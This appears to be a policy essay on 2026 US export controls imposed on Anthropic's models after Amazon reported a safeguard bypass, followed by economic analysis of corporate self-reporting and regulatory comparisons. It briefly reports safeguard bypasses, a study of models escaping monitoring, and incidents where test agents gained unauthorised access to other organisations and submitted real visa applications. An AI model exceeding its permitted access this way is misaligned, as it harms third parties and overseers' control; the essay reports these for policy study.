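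Fortune reported that Amazon's researchers found one within two days and promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. In an earlier report, Fortune (2026) could not establish whether Amazon had run its tests at the government's request. A source told Politico that officials had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

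The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, then called a meeting of senior officials. They spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, but the company refused, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Anthropic received the export control directive at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, from both models. The company could not check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. HSF Kramer describes the directive as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model.

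### What each side says happened

In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company for the controls. Officials said Anthropic could have avoided them if it had taken their first warnings seriously. They had also told the company that Fable would be the first test case for the new executive order, so they expected a prompt response. Fox Business also reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. If that is right, anyone could have obtained abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general sale.

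Anthropic called the finding minor and the process unfair. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it repeated that other models could find the same vulnerabilities and added that every other model it tried could produce the report's only demonstration of how to exploit one. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, reviewed the report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

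The two sides disagree even about the phone calls. The official says the company claimed that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and out of reach. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that there was no retreat, and that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The source said the first call included no details, only a request to take Fable down within 90 minutes.

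Anthropic's side denies only that the company refused to fix the flaw, and press accounts agree that it refused to withdraw the model. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether a developer should withdraw a product at officials' request before seeing their evidence. It probably should if the flaw is dangerous, since attackers could exploit it during any delay. If the flaw is minor, withdrawal would bring little benefit and would mean recalling a product that, by Anthropic's count, had reached hundreds of millions of people.

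The public evidence favors Anthropic's technical argument. Anthropic named the models it had compared with Fable, while officials have published nothing to support their view of the danger. But most of this evidence comes from Anthropic or people it consulted, and officials may have known things they could not publish.

### What Anthropic changed to get its models back

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. In his letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied this decision to promises Anthropic had made in private talks about security risks, future models and malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick also wrote that the department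 could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke those promises or if circumstances changed. The first condition assures Anthropic that it can keep its models available by keeping its promises. The second removes most of that assurance, because the department could restrict the models again even if Anthropic did everything it had agreed to.

The direct safety gain was an improved classifier, which Anthropic trained while working closely with the government. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also refuses more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic says that CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought this of the old safeguards too, the new classifier probably removed little risk, and the decision to shut the model down seems at odds with CAISI's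 opinion. CAISI's public reports are on hold, so outsiders have only Anthropic's account of what the agency concluded.

Anthropic might also have fixed the flaw without the controls, since it already had Amazon's report. The company had doubled its safeguards team a month earlier and had told customers to expect bypasses, so ignoring one would have been odd. The controls probably sped up the fix and raised its priority. Officials would say that the controls were also needed to get the company's attention, but Anthropic's side denies that.

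The restriction on Mythos 5 is harder to connect with Amazon's report, which was about Fable's safeguards. Mythos had fewer safeguards by design, and only selected defenders had access to it. Officials' separate worry about Chinese access to Mythos would better explain its restriction. The defenders lost their newest tool for two weeks, though they may have been able to go back to Mythos Preview, since the directive didn't cover other Anthropic models.

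Anthropic also made four broader commitments to the government:

- It would provide earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, with its own engineers working alongside the testers.
- It would notify officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It would set up teams for joint research and supply computing power for government testing.
- It would work with officials and competitors on a voluntary industry standard.

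Anthropic said the list mixed existing work with new proposals, and the government had already tested Fable before launch, so only part of the list resulted from the controls. The computing power could matter a good deal to an agency with CAISI's budget, but it would also make the agency more dependent on a company whose models it tests.

The most useful result may be a common scale for judging jailbreaks. Anthropic pointed out that developers had no agreed way to decide which findings were urgent, and that governments had none for deciding when to act. It began drafting a framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to score each jailbreak on four criteria: how much more it lets a user do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work is needed to turn it into an attack, and how easily someone could find it.

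The June dispute was largely about the first two. On Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass would score low on both, while a workaround that unlocked all of Mythos's abilities would score high. With an agreed scale, officials could have asked CAISI for a score before they acted. Anthropic has an interest in a scale that makes its own flaws look minor, so it matters a good deal who does the scoring.

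### Why Anthropic did not sue

Anthropic complied with the directive, negotiated, and left the legal challenge to one of its customers. HSF Kramer suggests that other businesses may get faster and better results by doing the same. Bove points to Anthropic's planned public share sale as a further motive. Investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May, and open hostility with the White House or the risk that officials might switch off its models again could have spoiled the sale.

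This was a sensible choice for Anthropic, but it strengthened the threat to other companies. No court had ruled against this use of export controls when the restrictions ended, so a competitor that received a similar letter would have no precedent to rely on.

Anthropic did ask for legal limits on the government's power. Its June statement said that officials should be able to block unsafe models under a fair and transparent law. In October it proposed a bill that would apply only where at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*. The bill would in effect make the Commerce Department, which had imposed the June controls, the only agency able to stop a model. If Anthropic's account of the June flaw is accurate, that threshold would have protected Fable.

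### OpenAI's limited launch

On 25 June, 13 days after the directive, news broke that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. According to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, OpenAI agreed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the company had made clear to officials that this was "not our preferred long term model".

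OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 may not have been a response to what happened to Anthropic. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline, and that officials had already previewed the model. The source said the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities, not because the government had become more heavy-handed. Companies had also limited launches before. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview in April on its own initiative, and OpenAI ran a similar programme, Daybreak, for its own cybersecurity model.

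Officials also asked the two companies for very different things. They wanted Anthropic to withdraw a product that people were already using, and OpenAI to delay a full launch by what Altman hoped would be a couple of weeks. A company could refuse the first request and accept the second even if it was equally afraid of the government in both cases.

Even so, the threat probably had some effect. Altman's objection shows that OpenAI was doing something it would not have chosen. The day before the news broke, he had discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. Lutnick's department had just shut down a competitor's product, as Altman surely remembered. Most likely, OpenAI would have shared the model anyway, and the June controls made it less willing to argue about the launch.

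The delay was short. OpenAI reportedly had clearance for a full release in July, and by mid-month the software developer Simon Willison was saying that competition from GPT-5.6 Sol had forced Anthropic to keep Fable in its subscription plans (Willison, 2026, *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*).

### Who chooses the first users

In July the government seemed to extend its influence from when models launched to which customers could use them. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now deciding which organisations could use the newest models, as Anthropic and OpenAI had previously done themselves (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official replied that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies", as quoted in Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who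 Gets OpenAI and Anthropic’s Most Powerful AI Models*.

Other statements fit CNBC's account better. Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 in September, it said it was coordinating with the government to expand access beyond a set of American organisations "as quickly as possible". Anthropic would not have needed to coordinate with the government or explain the wait if it had been free to choose its own partners.

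### Who joined after the controls

Most of the leading American developers attended the August briefing on the finished framework. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies taking part. Their participation looks less like a strong response to the threat when compared with what the same companies were doing before 12 June.

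| Company | Before the June controls | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Had a testing agreement from 2024; was showing officials GPT-5.6 | Limited its launch; took part in August |
| Google | Had signed a testing agreement in May | Took part in August |
| Microsoft | Had signed a testing agreement in May | Took part in August |
| Meta | Not among the five developers with agreements | Took part in August, after a public request from the White House |
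| Nvidia | Not among the five developers with agreements | Took part in August |

The May agreements were already a sharp change from the administration's earlier approach, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) noted. They came a day after reports that officials were considering mandatory vetting. Talk of a law may therefore have done more to get companies to participate than the export controls did, although fear of Mythos could explain both the talk and the agreements.

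Meta is the company most likely to have joined because of the June controls. About two weeks after the directive, the White House publicly called on it to submit its models, when refusing would have looked especially risky. But Meta also had an ordinary commercial reason to take part, since a developer that stayed out would have had to plan its launches without knowing rules that its competitors had read.

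Officials seem to have valued participation partly for publicity. They refused to publish the framework but told companies that they planned a public event to promote it, Semafor reported.

### British testers miss a model

In September the pressure on developers reduced outside testing. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to UK AISI. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that the company had never bypassed the institute before. On 24 September Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge of Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with the British until the US government had tested them, which is a likely reason for Anthropic's decision.

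A senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems first, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). This makes some sense, since a government that learns of a dangerous new hacking tool would want to fix its own computers before more people have access to the tool. But both governments had tested Fable before its launch in June, so if the policy already existed then, it had not prevented British testing.

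Anthropic had more reason than most to comply, even without a reminder from officials. The June directive had barred foreign nationals from its models, Lutnick could reinstate the directive, and giving an unreleased model to a foreign government might have looked like a provocation.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed the request within about three weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) described the change as a sign of a softer stance on international safety work. The reversal also had practical effects, as UK AISI later tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 and published its findings on the model's ability to escape monitoring.

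As far as outsiders can tell, the British went without one model, so the direct harm was small. The episode is still a clear case of a threat working against safety, because UK AISI publishes more than CAISI does and tests for a wider range of risks than the American order covers. Each company was cooperating with its own government when it kept a model from the British, and a count of participants in the American scheme would have shown no change.

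Launches later in the autumn are harder to assess because outsiders can't tell how long officials kept each model in review or whether they asked for changes. A company that wanted to copy its competitors' good behaviour would also have trouble finding out what they had done.

### What Anthropic reported afterwards

Anthropic kept disclosing problems after June, which suggests that punishment does not simply make companies secretive. On 30 July it revealed three incidents in which models under test had gained unauthorised access to other organisations, AFP reported. In October it told the State Department that a test model had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and the rest in August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form but found the real one when the copy failed to load, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident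 Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The department had not processed any of the applications.

These disclosures are weak evidence that the June controls made Anthropic more candid. OpenAI had admitted to the Hugging Face break-in nine days before Anthropic's July announcement, which gave every developer a reason to search its own records. The State Department could have traced the visa applications itself. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, and an incident that came out after the sale could have been very expensive. The disclosures do count against the simplest version of the opposite view, that a company will stop talking to officials who have punished it.

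The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded on 9 October by telling all developers to report such incidents and repair the damage. It called this a national security obligation but named no penalty for ignoring it (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). A few days later its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or a failure to take responsibility (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The five months between the first visa application and Anthropic's report may reflect slow detection rather than concealment. A warning that doesn't distinguish between the two gives developers some reason not to report old incidents they discover.

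Amazon's experience may affect companies' candor more than Anthropic's experience does. Amazon's researchers found a flaw in a partner's product and told the partner, as security researchers normally do. The day after Amazon's chief executive mentioned the flaw to officials, the product was no longer available. Other companies that test each other's models now know that a bug report can have this result. They might share fewer findings with the government, or developers might give partners less freedom to test. In July, by contrast, Anthropic began inviting outside researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable and promised to tell the government about the significant ones.

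## Whether the threat of punishment makes firms more or less candid

The threat of punishment can make a company more willing to report a problem it has found but less willing to look for one. A developer that expects government testers to find a dangerous ability in its AI model may as well report what it knows, but it might have preferred never to run the experiment that revealed the ability.

Economists have modelled both decisions, mostly with pollution in mind. In their models, the severity of the penalty matters less than one might expect.

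### Reporting a problem the company knows about

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell's 1994 model shows how the threat of punishment can lead firms to report their own violations. Suppose a company has broken a rule, the penalty is 100, and inspectors have a 40% chance of finding out. Keeping quiet then has an expected cost of 40, so the company will turn itself in if the regulator charges only 39 for doing so. The law still deters violations about as well as before, because anyone thinking of breaking the rule expects to pay about 40 either way. The regulator saves the cost of investigating companies that confess, and those companies face a known penalty instead of an uncertain one.

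The regulator still needs inspectors. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) compares them to a peacetime army, which a country must maintain to keep its threats credible.

In this model, a bigger penalty alone doesn't lead more companies to confess. If the penalty rises to 1,000, keeping quiet costs a company 400 on average, so it will report only if reporting costs less than 400. The discount for reporting has to be large enough to outweigh the chance of getting away with it. If a government punishes confession as heavily as discovery, only companies that are certain they will be caught will report.

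### Looking for a problem

Kaplow and Shavell assumed that companies know what they have done. Pfaff and Sanchirico point out that in a technical field they often don't. Occidental Petroleum, for example, estimated that it had to monitor 140,000 points for leaks at four facilities in Texas. AI developers have a similar difficulty, since nobody can list everything a model might do.

A firm that looks for problems also creates evidence that can be used against it, because staff write reports and some may later talk to officials. When the Coors Brewing Company reviewed its operations in Golden, Colorado, it found that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol. The state then sought more than $1 million in fines, although its officials would never have known about the emissions without the company's review.

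Pfaff and Sanchirico assume that a company is more likely to be caught if it has looked for problems. In one of their examples, the chance of detection is 30% for a company that has looked and 15% for one that hasn't. Suppose that a problem does 100 of harm and costs 60 to repair. The regulator might set the fine at 333, so that a company that finds the problem and leaves it alone expects to pay 100 and would rather repair it. But a company that never looks expects to pay only 50, which is less than the 60 it would spend on the repair if it looked, so it doesn't look even if looking is free.

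Doubling the fine to 667 solves this problem but creates another. A company that hasn't looked now expects to pay 100, so it would rather find the problem and repair it for 60. But if the repair costs 300, the company won't make it, and looking only raises its expected fine from 100 to 200. A higher fine therefore encourages companies to look for problems they can repair cheaply and discourages them from looking for problems that are expensive to repair.

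This is a serious problem for AI, because developers don't know how to fix some of the most important flaws. UK AISI's testers have found a way around the safeguards of every system they have tested. A developer that looks for such weaknesses will probably find some it can't remove, and its records will show that it knew about them.

### A worked example with both decisions

The following example is the author's own and comes from neither paper. Suppose that a model has a problem. If the developer knows about the problem and hides it, and outsiders expose it, this costs the developer *L*. The chance of exposure is *d*. Reporting the problem costs α*L*, where α is the share of the full penalty that remains after a confession. The developer reports what it has found if

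α < *d*

The size of *L* has dropped out, as it did in Kaplow and Shavell's model.

Now suppose that outsiders expose a problem that the developer never looked for. Officials and the public may be more forgiving, so this costs only γ*L*, where γ is less than 1. The law often makes this distinction. Pfaff and Sanchirico note that under American environmental criminal policy, a firm that knew about a harm and left it alone faces heavier punishment than one that didn't know. The developer therefore looks only if

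α < *d*γ

which is a harder condition to meet. With *d* at 0.4, α at 0.3 and γ at 0.5, the developer would report a problem it had found, because 0.3 is less than 0.4. But it prefers not to look, because 0.3 is more than 0.2.

The table sets *L* at 100 and changes one condition at a time.

| Situation | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of hiding | Expected cost of not looking | What the developer does |
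|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 30 | 40 | 20 | Would report, but doesn't look |
| Outsiders are more likely to expose problems (*d* = 0.7) | 30 | 70 | 35 | Looks and reports |
| Officials are more lenient after a report (α = 0.1) | 10 | 40 | 20 | Looks and reports |
| Ignorance is no excuse (γ = 1) | 30 | 40 | 40 | Looks and reports |
| Officials are harsher after a report (α = 0.6) | 60 | 40 | 20 | Doesn't look, and would hide what it found |

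The severity of the penalty matters again if looking for problems has its own costs or benefits. Suppose finding a problem is worth 15 to the developer, because it can sell a better product. In the starting case, looking and reporting has a net cost of 15, compared with 20 for not looking, so the developer looks. If *L* triples to 300, looking and reporting costs 90 − 15 = 75 and not looking costs 60, so the heavier penalty makes the developer stop looking.

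The opposite can also happen. If officials are lenient (α = 0.1) but testing costs 15, the developer doesn't test when *L* is 100, because its expected cost is 25 if it tests and 20 if it doesn't. When *L* is 300 it does test, because the expected costs are then 45 and 60. Heavier penalties strengthen whichever incentive is already there. People who disagree about whether threats make companies more open could both be right, about companies in different situations.

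The example leaves out that looking makes exposure more likely. Including this would make the developer more willing to report what it had found, but no more willing to look. The assumption about γ is also questionable. If a developer skipped a test that every competitor runs, the public might blame it at least as much as if it had known.

### How regulators can reward looking

Pfaff and Sanchirico's basic remedy is to fine companies that haven't looked for problems more heavily than companies that have, even if those that looked didn't report or repair what they found. Regulators can seldom see how hard a company has looked, so the paper suggests three indirect signs.

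One is how the regulator caught the company. Suppose that 70% of the companies caught after investigating are caught with the help of a revealing internal document, compared with 20% of those that never investigated. The regulator can then set a lower fine when it has found such a document, because the document suggests that the company was looking. With the detection rates above, fines of one and a third times the harm with a document and eight times the harm without one make the expected fine equal to the harm for both kinds of company. (Pfaff and Sanchirico print the lower fine as one-third of the harm, but their own probabilities don't balance at that figure.)

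Officials are naturally inclined to punish a developer more when investigators find a file showing that it knew about a weakness. If they always do this, other developers will learn to keep fewer files.

Officials could also add an extra penalty for problems that a company would have repaired if it had looked. They could punish an AI developer for a flaw that a standard test would have revealed and a cheap repair would have removed, but punish it less for flaws that nobody knows how to fix. They would need to know roughly what repairs cost, which is easier to estimate for a published jailbreak than for a newly discovered tendency to deceive.

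Disclosure is the simplest sign that a company has looked for problems, since it can't report what it hasn't found. But Pfaff and Sanchirico warn that companies might confess to minor problems to draw attention away from serious ones. A company that hasn't looked at all might even invent a moderate problem for the same reason.

### What companies told the Environmental Protection Agency

The EPA has tried to reward disclosure since 1995. Under its Audit Policy, as first written, the agency waived the punitive part of a fine if a company found a violation through systematic auditing, reported it within 10 days and corrected it within 60. It waived 75% of that part if the company found the violation another way. The policy excluded repeated violations and any that had caused, or might cause, serious harm. Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (2007) reports that nearly 3,500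 facilities disclosed violations under the policy between 1997 and 2003.

Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues (2002), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, argue that companies afraid of creating evidence audit less often and less earnestly. Much of what firms did disclose was minor. The published version finds that disclosed violations were more likely to be about reporting, and less likely to be about emissions, than those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing* reports that over 90% of disclosed violations concerned reporting or record-keeping, and raises the possibility that some were red herrings.

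A less suspicious explanation is that the policy offered no leniency for serious harm, so a company with a serious violation had little reason to use it. An AI programme that excused only minor flaws would probably also get many reports, but few about anything dangerous.

Researchers disagree about whether the fear of being caught makes companies disclose more. Toffel and Short, citing their own earlier work, report that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if inspectors had recently visited, officials had prosecuted them, or an EPA programme had singled them out. *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* compared 551 companies that disclosed a violation between October 1998 and September 2000 with 551 that regulators had caught, and found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased disclosure. But regulators mostly catch the companies they inspect, so the comparison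 group had probably faced considerable scrutiny too, which would make any effect of inspections hard to detect.

### Whether companies that confess improve

Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, tested whether facilities that disclosed violations later ran cleaner operations. They matched each disclosing facility with others in the same industry that had the same number of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two previous years. The matched sample had 19,986 facilities, of which 688 had disclosed. They measured pollution by the number of accidental or other abnormal releases of toxic chemicals, and compared how it changed in the two groups.

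After disclosing, facilities had 20% fewer abnormal releases than the comparison group's record would predict. That is about 0.35 fewer a year, from an average of 1.7. Inspections fell by 17%. The average conceals a large difference between facilities with clean records over the previous two years or so and those with recent violations:

| Change after disclosure | Clean record | Recent violations |
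|---|---|---|
| Abnormal toxic releases | 23% fewer | 7% fewer, not statistically significant |
| Inspections | 23% fewer | No detectable change |

Regulators seem to have taken self-disclosure as a good sign only when it came from a facility they already trusted, and this evidence suggests they were right. But matching can't rule out a selection effect. A company might disclose an old violation because it has just hired a better environmental manager, who would have reduced accidents even without the disclosure. Companies also report abnormal releases themselves, so one that became less thorough would appear to have fewer of them.

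The later version, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), again found that companies improved their environmental performance after disclosing, and that they complied better with the law. The compliance finding is harder to interpret because inspectors who visit less often tend to find fewer violations.

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010), the study most relevant to threats, used data on facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to examine when companies that promise to police themselves do so. They were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Companies with poor records were significantly less likely to keep their word.

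The EPA made explicit threats. In a letter to small steel mills, for example, it described disclosure as a "unique opportunity" before inspections increased. Companies that get such letters may have been less committed from the start than those that volunteer. Short and Toffel favour a different explanation, that a threat can undermine a company's own sense that it ought to comply.

In terms of the worked example, close surveillance raises *d*, which encourages both looking and reporting. An explicit threat mainly raises *L*, which can do good or harm. The findings fit this fairly well. They give some support to government investment in testing, and much less to punishing companies to deter others.

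Complete forgiveness doesn't seem to work either. The Boston College Center for Corporate Citizenship (2013) summarizes a study of manufacturers in which reduced penalties for self-reporting lowered both pollution and the number of inspections, while immunity generally raised both. A company that pays no penalty for violations it confesses has less reason to prevent them. So α should be low, but probably not zero.

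### Pilots who report their mistakes

American aviation protects people who report their own mistakes by separating the office that receives reports from the one that punishes. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake weeks earlier and survived, but TWA's pilots never heard about it.

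The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which had no power over them, began receiving the reports instead. NASA removes the names before it shares its findings. A pilot who reports an inadvertent violation within ten days can generally avoid a fine or suspension, though the FAA may still record the violation if it learns of it from another source. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

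NASA has received well over a million reports, so participation is high. The effect on safety is less certain. Toffel and Short quote a 2004 finding by Congress's audit office that the FAA and NASA had "no formal national evaluation program" for measuring how well the system worked. Flying became much safer over those decades, but aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved.

The programme also differs from AI review because individuals file most of its reports. A pilot who reports their own mistake loses little and may save their career, but a developer that reports a dangerous model might have to delay a product worth billions of dollars.

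### Nuclear operators who inspect one another

The nuclear industry is closer to AI, because the companies themselves have to be candid. After the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, spend a couple of weeks at a plant watching how people work, then give the plant's managers a confidential report and a grade. INPO also tells the chief executives of the other utilities how each plant is doing, and the industry's insurer considers the grades when setting premiums.

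The political scientist Joseph Rees studied the system in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the industry's belief that another serious accident anywhere could close every plant. That belief gave each company a strong interest in its competitors' safety and a reason to tell them about its own problems.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US nuclear industry's peer-review body, works alongside a strong regulator. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps inspectors at every plant and can shut a reactor down. INPO criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a harsh assessment, and senior executives left. Peer review had found the problem but couldn't make the company fix it until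 the regulator acted.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) gave some of its reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) voluntarily, on condition that the NRC didn't publish them. When a campaign group sued for access, a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the NRC could withhold the reports, partly because publication might make companies stop sharing. AI developers that volunteer test results could make a similar argument for confidentiality, which would encourage them to be candid with the government but leave the public less informed.

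Reactors became more reliable after 1979 and had far fewer emergency shutdowns. Rees gives INPO a large share of the credit, but the NRC tightened its own rules over the same years. Every American utility with a nuclear plant joined INPO, so there is no comparison group, and the same is true of frontier AI.

Aviation and nuclear power meet the conditions in the worked example better than AI does. A plant manager can report a weakness to INPO, which doesn't issue fines (a low α), and the NRC's inspectors may find a hidden problem anyway (a high *d*). In the United States, CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which took Anthropic's models offline, so a developer that shares a damaging result with CAISI's testers is sharing it with part of a department that can punish it. UK AISI, METR and the other outside evaluators can't punish developers this way, so they are closer to NASA and INPO.

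### What the American order protects

The June executive order gives developers some protection by requiring officials who receive a model to follow suitable rules on secrecy, security, insider threats, intellectual property and "use". A legal commentary on Mondaq noted that officials would settle the details later, including the safeguards for model weights and trade secrets. They did so in the framework they have refused to publish. Steptoe's *President Trump Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Review* adds that the order doesn't define how trusted partners must protect a developer's intellectual property.

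These terms deal mainly with leaks, such as a stolen model or a trade secret that reaches a competitor. They don't offer leniency to a developer that reports a dangerous flaw in its own model. The word "use" might limit what officials can do with what they learn, but only if the framework gives it that effect, and the order leaves agencies' existing powers intact. The text covers access to the model itself but doesn't mention internal experiments, failed safeguards or employees' warnings.

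Steptoe suggests that developers who take part may get less scrutiny from regulators or faster government purchasing. Less scrutiny would resemble the drop in inspections that Toffel and Short found. However, the order promises neither benefit, and according to Mondaq's commentary, participation would probably be close to compulsory in practice. If a company joins because it has no real choice, officials would learn little from its participation about whether to trust it.

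Section 4 of the order could make it riskier for companies to report some incidents. It directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers illegally. In 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' systems. Prosecutors would normally have to prove intent, so an accident during testing would make a weak case. But the section has no exception for companies that report such an accident themselves, and a careful company lawyer would want one before sending officials a detailed account.

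Toffel and Short list programmes at the US Justice Department, Defense Department and Securities and Exchange Commission that reward companies for disclosing fraud and other illegal conduct. Depending on the agency, the rewards include amnesty, limited liability, lenient prosecution and confidentiality. Officials could adapt these programmes for AI, but they would work only if developers believed that every agency would honour them.

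The order also creates a clearinghouse where government and industry can share information about software vulnerabilities and repair them. Its purpose is to protect software that AI might attack, though it could also become a channel for reporting dangerous behaviour by models.

### When a partner reports the problem instead

When a partner tests a developer's model, hidden problems are more likely to be exposed, as Anthropic discovered when Amazon told officials about its bypass of Fable. Suppose a developer would lose 100 if outsiders exposed a problem it had hidden, and 30 if it reported the problem itself. If the chance of exposure is 20%, the developer keeps quiet, with an expected loss of 20. If a partner's testing raises that chance to 60%, the expected loss from keeping quiet rises to 60, so the developer reports the problem.

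The partner has made the developer more candid but also 10 worse off, so a developer that can choose who tests its model has a reason to pick fewer partners or make them sign stricter confidentiality terms. Cloud providers and large customers are harder to exclude because the developer needs their business. Government access helps for the same reason, provided that the developer would be worse off refusing it.

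Officials could soften this effect by giving a developer credit for a prompt report even after a partner has found the flaw. In June, officials and Anthropic disagreed about whether the company had responded quickly enough, and no published rule set a deadline or a reward for a good response. If a rule gave developers a fixed number of hours to confirm a flaw, tell the government and propose a repair, those that met the deadline would keep some of the benefit of confessing. The deadline would have to be very short for a flaw that attackers could use immediately.

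### No direct testimony since June

By early December 2026, no developer, tester or official appeared to have said publicly that the June controls had changed what companies disclose to the government. Their silence doesn't show that nothing changed, because a developer that admitted to holding back results would invite the kind of treatment it feared, and testers who complained might lose their access.

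The indirect evidence is mixed. Anthropic kept reporting incidents after it was punished. It also redacted evidence from METR's assessment, but it said it was worried about competitors, not officials. Companies have commercial reasons for secrecy that even a perfect promise of government leniency wouldn't remove.

Evaluators with access to a company's records could measure candor more directly. Suppose outside testers independently find 20 serious weaknesses in a model, and the developer had already reported 12 of them. The evaluators could then search the developer's internal records for the other eight. If six appeared there, the developer had found those six but not reported them. If none did, it had probably not looked hard enough, or had been careful about what it wrote down. Repeating this with each new model would show whether the developer searched or reported differently after an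 event like the June controls, but nobody seems to have recorded the pre-June figures needed for comparison.

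## Whether threats written into law work better than informal ones

The companies that Washington pressed informally in 2026 also faced threats written into law elsewhere. California's frontier AI law took effect in January, and the European Union gained the power to fine model developers in August. Critics of Washington's informal approach want Congress to pass a law too, because a law can specify what a company must do, who can punish it and how it can appeal.

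| | Informal federal pressure | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can act | Any agency with a suitable power | The European Commission, through its AI Office | The state attorney general, through the courts |
| Grounds | No public standard | Breach of duties listed in the Act | Failure to publish, report or follow the company's own framework |
| Heaviest penalty | Loss of the product | Loss of the product, or a fine of 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |
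| Warning and appeal | Phone calls, then a letter; requests are hard to challenge | Preliminary findings and a hearing before any fine, then an appeal to the EU's Court of Justice | A lawsuit that the company can contest before it pays |

Both laws are easier to predict than the federal arrangement. But a company can respond to a clear rule by doing only what it requires, and legislators may need years to correct a rule that misses the danger.

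### Europe's voluntary code

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. Thirteen independent experts wrote a code of practice to help companies meet these duties, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but the Act binds companies either way. A company that does not sign has to "demonstrate compliance through other means", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

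The European Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. TechInformed reported that xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticized the rest of the code for "overreach". It also reported that no Chinese company was on the early list. Meta refused to sign any of the code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025).

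Signatories get some assurance in return, though its value is hard to judge. The Commission promises them "increased trust", and Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) describes the benefit as legal certainty. More specifically, Article 101 of the Act requires the Commission to consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine, so signing can reduce the punishment. In the bargaining model, signing lowers *q*, the chance that a cooperating company suffers anyway, but not to zero.

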